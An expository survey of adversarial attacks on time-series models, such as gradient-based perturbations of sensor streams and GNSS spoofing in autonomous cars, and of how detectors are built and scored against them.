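# Adversarial attacks on time-series data and how to detect them in the sensor streams of autonomous systems

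## Sensor streams, time-series models and the vocabulary of attack and detection

An adversarial attack on a time series is a small, deliberate change to a sequence of readings, chosen to make a machine-learning model produce the wrong output. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers and later in models that process sensor data, which matters for any car, drone or satellite that relies on them. Control engineers study a similar problem, which is how to detect that someone has falsified the measurements in an automated plant.

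*A Commute in Data* (Schäfer, Santana and colleagues, 2018) describes comma2k19, a public dataset of 2,019 one-minute recordings that the company comma.ai made in two ordinary cars on California's Highway 280. A satellite-positioning (GNSS) receiver, such as GPS, logged position and speed ten times a second. An inertial unit, a chip with accelerometers and gyroscopes, logged 100 times a second. Wheel speed and steering angle came from the car's internal network, the CAN bus, at about 50 readings a second.

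A model needs all of these sensor streams aligned in time. *Prediction-Based GNSS Spoofing Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Dasgupta, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) uses the satellite timestamps as the reference and interpolates the other sensors' readings to match. It scales every signal to between 0 and 1, then feeds speed, steering angle and forward acceleration to an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one time step to the next. The network predicts the distance the car will cover before the next satellite fix, which is about 2.7 metres at 27 metres per second.

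Many models process the stream in windows, each a stretch of consecutive readings. If x_t stands for all the readings at step t, a window of length L ending at t is the block x_(t−L+1), …, x_t. The next window usually starts one step later, so it shares all but one step with the previous window. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes a satellite-spoofing detector for cars that uses such windows. For each window, the detector outputs the probability that the satellite readings are false at the last step, using only present and past data. With L = 20 and ten steps a second, such a model would use the last two seconds of readings and produce a new estimate every tenth of a second.

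### Three tasks and two archives

A time series is an ordered sequence of readings, with one value per step (univariate) or several (multivariate). Attackers have targeted three kinds of model that take time series as input.

A classifier assigns a whole series to one of several classes. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) uses the FordA dataset as its vehicle example. Each FordA series holds 500 measurements of engine noise, and the classifier decides whether a certain symptom is present in an automotive subsystem. An attacker would want the classifier to label a faulty engine as healthy.

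A forecasting model predicts future readings rather than class labels, so an attacker tries to increase its error. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that early work adapted attacks on image classifiers by replacing the classification loss with the mean squared error of the forecast. *INTARG* (2026) lists attacks with more specific goals, which steer a prediction towards a chosen value or bias it consistently upwards or downwards.

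An anomaly detector scores how unusual each window or time step looks and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. An attacker can hide a real anomaly or trigger false alarms until the operator ignores them. Some defences now come with certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the detector's output. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) provides certificates for budgets measured by dynamic time warping, a distance that tolerates local stretching and shifting in time.

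Most experiments use datasets from two public archives. The UCR archive, from the University of California, Riverside, began in 2002 with 16 univariate datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes the archive's expansion to 128. The UEA archive, from the University of East Anglia and collaborators, is the multivariate counterpart and started with the 30 datasets introduced in *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018).

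Neither archive has much to do with vehicles. Many UCR "time series" are not ordered by time. Of the first 25 datasets in an alphabetical list in *TimePoint* (2025), ten derive from images, such as the outline of an arrowhead, and two are spectra of beef and coffee. The UEA sets are mostly human movement, brain and heart signals, and sound. Middlehurst and colleagues have since enlarged that archive to 133 problems, but going by the descriptions in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026), only five of them were recorded aboard a vehicle. One concerns driver distraction, one engine faults, and three the road surface, and none has attacks among its labels.

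Archive series also differ from sensor streams in that they have already been cut to length around the pattern of interest, and every series belongs to one of the listed classes. Dau and colleagues repeat a criticism of this using their cricket data, in which each series is one of twelve umpire's signals, although the umpire signals nothing for perhaps 99% of a real game. A car's sensor stream is also uneventful most of the time, so a detector that does well on archive data still needs to be tested for false alarms over hours of ordinary driving.

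### How small is small?

Let x be the original window, η the change and f the model. An adversarial perturbation satisfies

x′ = x + η, ‖η‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. For a forecaster, the last condition becomes that the forecast moves by more than a stated amount, and for an anomaly detector, that the score crosses the threshold.

The bars around η denote a norm, which measures the size of a whole sequence of changes as one number. The maximum norm, ‖η‖∞, is the size of the largest single change. The Euclidean norm, ‖η‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table adds three invented perturbations to five consecutive satellite speed readings, in metres per second, that Dasgupta and colleagues reproduce from comma2k19.

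| Time (s) | Speed | Alternating | Spike | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 26.790 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | 26.838 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.2 | 26.724 | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| 0.3 | 26.858 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.4 | 26.793 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| **Maximum norm** | | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| **Euclidean norm** | | 0.112 | 0.11 | 0.112 |

A budget of 0.05 in the maximum norm rules out the spike, while a budget of 0.112 in the Euclidean norm allows all three perturbations. A value of ε therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the norm. The gap between the two norms widens with the length of the series. If each of 500 readings moves by 0.05, the maximum norm is still 0.05 but the Euclidean norm is about 1.1.

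Neither norm depends on the order of the values, either. The alternating and constant perturbations are the same size by both measures, but in a navigation system that adds up speed to get distance, the alternating one almost cancels out. The constant one puts the car's estimated position off by three metres after a minute, which is most of a lane's width.

Units also make ε hard to interpret. Most UCR series are z-normalised, meaning that the archivists shifted each to a mean of zero and divided it by its standard deviation. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attack the archive with ε = 0.1, they let each reading change by up to a tenth of its series' standard deviation. That would be less than 0.005 metres per second for the five steady speeds above, but nearly 0.8 for a window in which the car brakes evenly from 27 metres per second to a standstill. The same ε can therefore be far below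 a sensor's noise or well above it.

### Noise, faults, rare events and attacks

Sensor readings always contain noise. For inertial sensors of a type fitted to a car's wheels, *Pure Inertial Navigation in Challenging Environments* (2026) gives a gyroscope bias of 10 degrees per hour, enough to turn an uncorrected heading by one degree in six minutes. Readings from healthy sensors also differ. In the comma2k19 sample, which was recorded without any attack, the speed from the car's network is about 27.05 metres per second, while the satellite receiver measured 26.79 at nearly the same instant. That difference is five times the constant perturbation in the table.

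A fault is a component that has broken or worn out. For AutomotiveRoadTrials, one of the five vehicle datasets in the enlarged UEA archive, the experimenter drove a 2002 Renault Twingo and deliberately disturbed its fuel injection, ignition and engine-temperature signal. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) distinguishes faults from attacks by their origin, because faults follow the physics of the component, while an intelligent adversary can design an attack that doesn't follow the way parts wear out.

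A rare event is an unusual situation that the sensor records correctly. The road-surface datasets contain speed bumps and raised crosswalks, which jolt an accelerometer and can produce readings that look like errors. A detector trained without examples of hard braking may flag it, and a car that then discards its own correct readings is worse off than one with no detector. Training recordings should therefore include such events. The 98 hours of British driving used for *R-WhONet* (2022) include hard braking, roundabouts and sharp turns.

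An attack differs from all of these because a person chose the values and could have chosen them to look ordinary, so a detector of unusual data does not necessarily detect attacks. A normalcy model, for example, models only clean data and flags whatever does not fit. It will flag speed bumps and broken thermometers, which are not attacks, and it can miss an attack whose readings all fit. The simulated attacks in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) avoid abrupt changes in the reported speed so that their readings look ordinary. Sabir and colleagues instead use a residual, the difference between a reading and its predicted value. Theirs compares the displacement between two satellite fixes with the displacement implied by the car's own motion sensors. Even so, they warn that the traces of a gradual attack may overlap with ordinary variation in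 the residual.

*On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (Roy and Dey, 2023) presents a method for telling attacks from faults in a linear system, ẋ = Ax + Bu + η, where x is the state, u the commands to the actuators and η an unexplained input. An attacker who tampers with the commands can only produce inputs of the form Bα. A fault produces inputs of the form Ef, where E describes how faults act on the system. The method estimates η from the measurements and checks which of these two sets of inputs the estimate is closer to. In a simulation with one fault and one attack, the method classified both correctly.

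If a command α has exactly the same effect as a fault, so that Bα = Ef, no measurement can distinguish the two. Roy and Dey call this a fault-mimicking attack, though their method for constructing one gives only the closest approximation when no exact match exists. They also assume that the sensor readings are authentic, which does not hold when an attacker falsifies them.

### What the attacker knows and where the change enters

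A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute how each reading affects the output. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, but can train a surrogate model, attack it and hope that the perturbation also works on the original. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one network also lowered the accuracy of another with a different architecture. In the context of detection, a gray-box attacker knows the model but not the detector, while an adaptive attacker knows both and designs the attack to evade the detector.

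A threat model describes what the attacker knows and can do, and it should also list which readings the attacker can change. Sabir and colleagues assume the attacker controls the satellite readings but not the motion sensors. Their residual depends on this assumption because an attacker who could alter both consistently would leave no disagreement to detect.

The change can enter at four places:

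- **The physical world.** The attacker alters the thing being measured, and the sensor reports it faithfully.
- **The sensor.** The attacker makes it report something false by physical means or by radio, light or sound. This is sensor spoofing, and civilian satellite receivers are an obvious target because the signals are weak and unencrypted.
- **The data link.** The attacker alters messages between sensor and computer, for instance on the CAN bus.
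- **The stored data.** The attacker edits a recording after the fact.

Experiments on the archives belong to the last case, though this is usually left unstated. They let the attacker see the whole series before choosing η and set every reading to any value within the budget. Someone spoofing a moving car's sensors has to commit to each false reading before the next true one exists, and get it through a receiver that may filter or reject it. A result on stored data can therefore show that a model has a weakness, but not whether anyone could exploit it on the road.

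### Scoring a detector

The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs or time steps that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of clean ones it flags. Accuracy is a poor substitute for these rates when attacks are rare. If one time step in 10,000 is under attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it as an attack if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

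The area under the ROC curve can make a detector look better than it is, because it includes thresholds nobody would use in a vehicle. A detector that gives ten verdicts a second gives 36,000 in an hour of driving, so a false alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms. The detection rate at a very low false alarm rate is a better measure of a detector's usefulness.

Scores that depend on how common attacks are in the test data need similar care. These include precision, the share of alarms that are real, and the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacked steps and flags 1% of clean ones. If half of the test data is under attack, about 99% of its alarms are real. If only one step in 10,000 is under attack, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alarms are real.

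Another measure for live streams is detection delay, the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm. Some delay is likely when a detector works on windows, because the first window to overlap an attack contains only one false step among many true ones. Sabir and colleagues report that their detector detected both attack onsets in one of their datasets within four sampling steps. Two onsets are a small sample, and the delay in seconds depends on the sampling rate. A car travelling at 27 metres per second covers about 11 metres in four steps at ten steps a second, and 108 metres at one step a second.

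## How an adversarial perturbation of a time series is computed

If an attacker can move each of 500 readings up or down by at most ε, there are 2^500 possible perturbations even counting only those that move every reading by the full ε. Most of these achieve little because the effects of the individual changes on the output cancel out. Attackers use the model's gradient, or a substitute for it, to find a perturbation that works without searching through these combinations.

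The loss J(x, y) measures how far a network's output for the input series x is from the label y. A training algorithm computes how J changes with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how J changes with each reading in x. The result, ∇J, contains one number for each reading. A positive number means that raising that reading slightly would increase the loss.

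### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for images in 2015. It computes the perturbation in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

The attacker runs the window through the model, computes the loss, backpropagates to get its gradient with respect to the readings, and keeps only the sign of each entry. Each reading then goes up by ε if its entry is positive and down by ε if it is negative. The attacker discards the size of each entry because the maximum norm lets every reading move by the full ε, and moving any of them less gains nothing. The attacker doesn't need the true label. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked their test series without using the test labels.

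A linear model shows why this works. Suppose a detector multiplies four readings by the weights 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. For the readings 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 the score is −0.13, so there is no alarm. An attacker who wants a false alarm needs to raise the score. Its gradient is simply the list of weights, so the signs are +, −, +, −. With ε = 0.1 the readings become 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the score rises by

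0.1 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.14,

to 0.01, which triggers the alarm. In general the shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and for a linear model no other perturbation within the same maximum-norm budget can do better.

Random noise of the same size does much less. If each of the four readings moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.07. The gap widens with length. For n readings with weights of similar size, the attacker's shift grows in proportion to n but the random shift only in proportion to √n. At 500 readings the attacker does about 22 times better than noise, so a model can cope well with a noisy sensor and still fail under an attack of the same amplitude. (Many networks average over time before they decide, which shrinks each reading's weight as the series gets longer. The attacker's shift then needn't grow, but the advantage over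 noise still does.)

### Smaller steps, with clipping

Real networks aren't linear, so the gradient at x is only a reliable guide close to x. A jump of the full ε can overshoot. The basic iterative method (BIM), which some papers call iterative FGSM, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start with x′ = x.
2. Compute the gradient at x′ and move every reading by a small step α: x′ ← x′ + α · sign(∇J(x′, y)).
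3. Clip each reading back into the budget: x′ ← min(x + ε, max(x − ε, x′)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

With ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, three upward steps would raise a reading of 2.00 to 2.12, so the clipping line sets it to 2.10. If the sign of the gradient then changes, the next step lowers the reading to 2.06, a correction FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same loop but starts from a random point within the budget rather than from x itself. The random start makes the search less likely to get stuck at a poor local maximum, and an attacker can repeat the search from several starting points. PGD is not always the stronger attack, despite its reputation. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, BIM raised the mean squared error of four forecasting models by an average of 6.3%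 on data from electricity transformers, and PGD raised it by 4.6%. PGD also did worse on the other two datasets. This is probably because both attacks took ten steps of ε/10, which is just enough to move a reading from the centre of the budget to its edge, but not enough if the reading starts on the opposite side of the centre from that edge. A claim that a model withstands PGD therefore means little without the step size and the number of steps.

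### What these attacks did to stored series

In 2019 these methods were well known for images but almost untried on time series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between its layers, on each of 85 UCR datasets and attacked the test series with ε = 0.1. FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%, apparently in percentage points. On FordA, the engine-noise dataset, the reductions were 57.9% and 70.2%. At larger values of ε, BIM brought accuracy on FordA close to zero, while FGSM became less effective, as one would expect if its single large step overshoots.

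They then fed the same perturbed series to a fully convolutional network that had not been used to compute the perturbations. Its accuracy fell by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM. BIM's lead over FGSM shrank from about 14 points to fewer than 5, which suggests that part of the benefit of BIM's extra steps is specific to the model under attack. These conditions favoured transfer, since both networks are convolutional and were trained on the same series. Transfer between forecasting models can be much weaker. On the road-traffic data in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, BIM perturbations increased the squared error by 3.1% on the model they were computed for and by only 0.6% on other models.

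Short series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, with only 24 readings per series, was the second most resistant dataset to both attacks, and the example that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plot changed class only when ε was at least 0.3. This fits the linear calculation, but length can't be the whole explanation. Three of the six most resistant datasets were simulated, and the researchers suggest that classes designed to look different to people may also be harder to confuse with small changes.

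Forecasting models are vulnerable to the same methods. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) attacked an LSTM that predicts a household's daily electricity use from readings scaled to between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.05, FGSM raised the model's error by 54% and BIM raised it by 68%. At ε = 0.25, FGSM raised it by 390% and BIM by 499%.

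Their second model, which predicts how many days a hard disk has left, shows why values of ε are hard to compare when data are scaled differently. They call the model inherently robust to small perturbations because ε values of 0.05 to 0.2 raised its error by less than 5%. But they had scaled the disk data to between 0 and 255, so an ε of 0.2 is less than a thousandth of the range. At ε = 3, which is 1.2% of the range, FGSM raised the disk model's error by 73%. The household model's error rose by less than that when the attacker could change its inputs by 5% of their range. Relative to the range of the inputs, the disk model looks more fragile than the household model.

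### Attacks without the target's gradient

An attacker who can't see inside the target can deliberately exploit transfer. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) attacked two classifiers this way. One was a fully convolutional network. The other, which has no gradient, gives a new series the label of the training series closest to it under dynamic time warping.

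The attacker first runs some series through the target classifier, then trains a small "student" network to reproduce its classifications. The attacker also trains a generator, a second network that takes a series and the student's gradient for it and outputs an altered version. The generator's loss penalises both the difference between the altered series and the original and the student's failure to choose the class that the attacker wants. Finally, the attacker gives the altered series to the target. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the target's class labels, not its probabilities or training data.

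Karim and colleagues tested this on 42 UCR datasets, mostly sensor and medical signals, and report successful attacks on all of them, though some required tuning. On the Trace dataset, most of the attacks produced no adversarial series until the researchers changed the target class. They also report numbers of successes rather than success rates, such as 761 for the black-box attack on FordB and 3 for Car, so it is hard to tell how often an attack would work. The white-box attack on the convolutional network produced the most adversarial series. The paper is inconsistent about which classifier better resists the black-box attack.

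Query-based search needs no student model. The attacker submits a slightly altered series to the target, looks at the output, keeps the alteration if it helped, and tries again. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of calls to the model at hundreds or thousands for each input. An attacker who owns a copy of the target device can make that many. An attacker who could only watch a live detector that gives ten verdicts a second would need 100 seconds for a thousand queries, and the window under attack would have passed by then.

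Search can also have little effect for the amount of computation it requires. One attack tested in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one. It raised the forecasters' squared error by 0.9% on the transformer data, while FGSM raised it by 6.1%. On the traffic data, the Bayesian attack slightly improved the forecasts.

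Generators can also save time when the attacker does have the gradient. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) train a network G to produce the perturbation ε · tanh(G(x)), where the tanh function keeps each change within ±ε. Training G requires gradients through the target, whose weights stay fixed, but afterwards the attacker needs only one pass through G for each new series. In a second version, the attacker computes BIM perturbations for a set of training series once, stores them, and trains G to imitate them. The researchers present this version as suitable when access to the target is limited, although computing the stored perturbations still requires gradients.

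The tests covered three datasets and three types of target network, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4, at least three times the value in the 2019 study. BIM had the highest fooling rate (the share of series whose predicted class changes) in six of the nine combinations of dataset and network, and a generator trained through the target had the highest in the other three. On the Strawberry dataset, for example, the best generator fooled a residual convolutional network on 97.3% of series and BIM on 96.9%. On PowerCons, BIM reached 88.7% against the same type of network and the best generator 74.4%. The generator figures are the best results from several designs, and an attacker would not know in advance which design would do best. The generator's advantage is speed, which matters most when the data arrive live.

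### Acting before the next reading arrives

All of these attacks need the whole series, which isn't available on a live stream. Gong and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. As an attacker waits to see more of a window, fewer readings are left to change, until none remain.

They write the perturbation at step t as

r_t = g(x_1, …, x_(t−d−1)),

where d is the delay from computing the false signal and emitting it. The function g is a recurrent network that learns by imitation. The researchers first run an ordinary attack on complete recordings. They then train g to predict, from the beginning of each recording, the perturbation that the ordinary attack chose for a later step. This can work only because past readings carry information about future ones. In a car's speed signal they carry a good deal.

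The attacker also has limited time to compute the perturbation. An inertial unit that logs 100 readings a second leaves 10 milliseconds for each reading. If g takes longer than that, Gong and colleagues have it output a batch of future values, though the later values in the batch are based on older information. *ROOM* (2022) rules out iterative attacks such as BIM against real-time systems because they are too slow. One alternative is a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that the attacker computes in advance to work on many inputs. It needs no computation during the attack, but it can't adapt to what the sensor is measuring.

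An attacker may also want to act rarely to avoid notice. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studies an attacker who can attack only k of the n inputs in a stream, with k much smaller than n, and can't return to an input after letting it pass. Using up the attacks early may mean missing easier targets later, so the attacker has to watch for a while to learn what a good target looks like. But if the attacker waits too long, the stream may end before all k attacks are used.

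*INTARG* combines this kind of selection with limited memory. Its white-box attacker keeps only a rolling buffer of recent readings and acts at fewer than 10% of time steps. The target is a convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead. For each forecast, another model supplies a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. When the interval is wide compared with recent ones, the attacker applies FGSM, BIM or a variant of BIM with momentum.

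The paper's main result is that choosing which moments to attack raises the forecasting error at the attacked steps by a factor of up to 2.42, compared with a baseline attack that doesn't select them, not with clean forecasts. On data from 25 homes in Texas, BIM with ε = 0.05 produced an error of 0.241 when the attacker chose the moments and 0.100 for the baseline attack. On a second dataset, from a single household, the largest factor was 2.17.

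Even these comparisons may be unreliable. *INTARG* treats a wide interval as a sign that the model is confident, but elsewhere explains that intervals widen when demand is volatile. If so, the attacker acts when the model is least certain, and the error at those moments would probably be above average even without an attack. The FGSM and BIM errors in the single-household baseline also match, to three decimals, the ones that Krishan and colleagues published for an LSTM working on daily averages, whereas *INTARG* attacks a convolutional network on data recorded every minute. If the figures come from that work, the factor of 2.17 compares two different forecasting tasks. Choosing when to attack is sensible, but these numbers don't show how much it helps.

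### One change, many windows

When a model's 96-reading window advances one reading at a time, each reading appears in 96 windows. An attack that treats every window as a separate input may raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next. An attacker could not do this with a real sensor, because it reports each reading only once.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* therefore allows only one change per reading. For each time step, the attacker adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain it and moves the reading in the direction that increases their combined loss. The attacker repeats this in small steps with clipping, as in BIM, and adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous direction. Each reading could change by up to 10% of its value. On average, the attack raised the squared error by 10.9% on the transformer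 data, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic.

Under the same rule, BIM's increases were 6.3%, 7.5% and 3.1%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to BIM, because the researchers computed its perturbations window by window and then picked one of the conflicting values for each reading at random. All of these increases are far below those reported by Krishan and colleagues, whose LSTM used only the previous day as input and so had no overlapping windows. The models, data and budgets also differ, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to the overlap.

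*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) examines a classifier used at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles away from the beam and into an absorber. To align a crystal, operators rotate it while two monitors record radiation losses, and a convolutional network classifies each window of the two signals as showing good alignment, partial alignment or none. The researchers were concerned about plausible noise rather than deliberate attacks, so their perturbations combine a component shared by both monitors' signals with a smaller, separate component for each.

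On 296 clean test windows, the classifier's accuracy was 0.939. Under PGD, it fell to 0.872 with a total budget of 0.06 standard deviations per signal, 0.794 with 0.12 and 0.392 with 0.24. The 0.12 budget is the study's conservative upper bound on ordinary sensor fluctuations. The accuracies under PGD may overestimate the classifier's robustness, because PGD can miss perturbations that would cause errors.

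The study also shows how an attack can look stronger than it is. Before classifying a window, the software z-normalises it and pads it with zeros to a fixed length. When a standard attack tool was applied directly to these processed values, it reported an accuracy of only 0.095. When Fink and colleagues checked the same perturbations against the real software and the allowed noise, accuracy was 0.767. Most of the apparent successes relied on inputs that the software could never produce, such as ones with altered padding zeros. To avoid this, they perturb the raw signal and compute the gradient through the normalisation step as well. Attacks on archive series that are already normalised deserve the same check, because a deployed classifier that normalises its own input might undo part of the perturbation.

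Finally, Fink and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would mislead the classifier over a run of windows. On one recording they optimised it jointly for windows 190 to 205, and the prediction changed from good to partial alignment in all sixteen. An operator who dismisses one odd prediction might well believe sixteen in a row. This is only one example, though, and they had the full recording when they computed the perturbation. In a live attack, an attacker could change only the newest reading at each step, because the older readings in the window would already be fixed. They define this harder problem formally but don't test it.

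## What separates time-series attacks from image attacks

FGSM and BIM use the same formulas on sensor data as on images, but much of the other research on image attacks doesn't carry over to time series. A time series usually has fewer values than an image, and usually nobody is looking at it. Its values have an order and physical units, and its channels often measure the same motion.

### Fewer values, fixed order, physical limits

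A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values. The nine datasets in Belkhouja and Doppa's *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) have between 30 and 1,200 values per input. In the linear calculation, an attacker does √n times better than random noise of the same amplitude, where n is the number of values. That factor is almost 400 for the image but only about 5 to 35 for these series, so an attacker generally has to move each reading further. Some image attacks change a single pixel. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Time series adversarial attacks* that the same attack on a series would need an extreme value at one time step, which would be very noticeable.

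Unlike an image, a stream has no natural starting point, and an attacker may not know where the model's next window begins. In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) studied a perturbation that an attacker would play on a loop while a device records one-word speech commands. When they optimised it for a single alignment with the recording, it changed 35% of the classifier's correct predictions at that alignment and fewer than 15% at any other. When they shifted it by a random amount at every training step, it changed roughly 30% to 37% of them wherever in the loop the recording began.

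Unlike pixel values, sensor readings have no fixed range in common. But physics limits how fast they can change, whereas any pixel value can sit next to any other. Suppose an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 0.5 metres per second from a speed signal with ten readings a second. Consecutive readings then differ by an extra 1 metre per second, which implies an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. A limit on acceleration would catch this, but not the alternating perturbation of 0.05 from the earlier table, because the noise in those satellite speeds already implies accelerations of up to 1.3 metres per second squared.

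### Would anyone notice?

Researchers disagree about how visible these attacks are. *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, 2023) calls time series "natively hard to interpret and therefore easier to corrupt". *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard attacks leave artefacts that a person or a simple detector can easily spot.

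The first claim is a remark in an introduction, and Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar did not test it on people. They used perturbations of ε = 0.1 on UCR series, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 decibels, so the perturbation had about a hundredth of the signal's power. Their detector relies on the perturbations being visible as small local artefacts in recurrence plots, which are images of how similar each pair of readings is.

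Sokerin and colleagues support their claim with example plots and with discriminators, networks they trained to tell perturbed series from clean ones. Across six UCR datasets and four types of classifier, the discriminators' average F1 score against an iterative version of FGSM was about 0.76. This is a modest result, since a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67 if half the series were perturbed. The perturbations may also have been larger than in the other study, because the attack as they describe it has no clipping step, so 40 steps of 0.01 could move a reading by 0.4.

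In Pialla and colleagues' plots of a series from the Beef dataset, BIM with ε = 0.1 leaves an obvious sawtooth because clipping pushes many readings to the upper or lower limit of the perturbation budget. But when they trained a small convolutional network to distinguish BIM's perturbed series from clean ones, it was right only about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Whether a perturbation is visible probably depends on the series. Beef spectra are smooth, so a sawtooth stands out, but the same sawtooth in a recording of engine noise would be hard to see without the original beside it. Sokerin and colleagues are right about smooth series that someone plots, and Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar are right about noisy series and any series that nobody plots.

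There is little direct evidence on whether people notice altered time series. Wang, Du and colleagues also refer to the "high visual sensitivity of time series to perturbations", and in *TSFool* (2022) they report two studies with 65 volunteers. In seven questions, volunteers judged whether a series altered by the TSFool attack looked more like its original class or the class the model had assigned. In seven more, they judged whether TSFool's altered series or PGD's fitted the original class better. The researchers conclude that the answers support their measure of how well an altered series blends in with its class. However, the volunteers were comparing series with examples, so the studies don't show whether someone would notice an attack they weren't looking for.

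Whether a person would notice the attack hardly matters in a moving car, because only software processes the sensor stream. Detection depends on whether an algorithm can find traces of the attack without raising too many false alarms.

### Does the altered series keep its label?

Anyone can see that a slightly altered photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign. People can rarely tell by looking whether an altered time series still represents the same thing. One exception is a set of recordings of people writing digits in the air. Pialla and colleagues changed a classifier's answer on 82.9% of these recordings, and the digits they plotted still looked the same.

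For most sensor data, an attack can do harm without showing that the classifier lacks robustness. The label "faulty engine" describes the engine, which stays faulty when an attacker alters the recording. Making the recording look healthy is therefore harmful, however large the change. But if the altered recording is just like one from a healthy engine, no classifier could have labeled it correctly, so the attack is not evidence of a weakness in this one.

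Limiting the norm of a perturbation doesn't guarantee that a series keeps its true label. In the ChlorineConcentration dataset, Belkhouja and Doppa found series from different classes that were no more than 0.3 apart in Euclidean distance, about the size of the FGSM perturbations they were using. In HAPT, a dataset of human movements, an attack designed for images often changed a reading by 1.5 or more, while many pairs of series with different labels differed by less than that at every reading. These comparisons suggest that the attacks may have changed some true labels, but they don't prove it, because a perturbation large enough to reach another class can still move the series in a different direction.

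### Dynamic time warping

Norms also exaggerate some differences that hardly matter. For example, x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and z = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) contain the same bump one step apart. They differ by 1 at two positions, so their Euclidean distance is √2, the same as the distance between x and (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), which has a bump three times as long.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows one reading to match several consecutive readings in the other series, as long as the matches stay in order. It fills in a grid of costs:

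C(i, j) = |x_i − z_j| + the smallest of C(i−1, j−1), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j).

Here C(i, j) is the smallest total difference from matching the first i readings of x with the first j readings of z. The first cell is |x_1 − z_1|, and cells outside the grid don't count. The grid for the example is below, with x down the side and z along the top.

| | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
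| **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two bumps line up in the third row and second column. Their difference is 0 and the smallest neighbouring value is also 0, so the accumulated difference stays at 0. The DTW distance is the number in the bottom right corner, which is 0.

This tolerance suits a classifier that recognizes shapes, but it can hide differences that matter to a vehicle. The DTW distance between (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) is 0 as well, because the single 1 can match all three. If these numbers were speeds, the second car would have travelled three times as far. An attacker with a DTW budget of zero could therefore still corrupt a position estimate, so a detector needs to check clock times and accumulated distance as well as shape.

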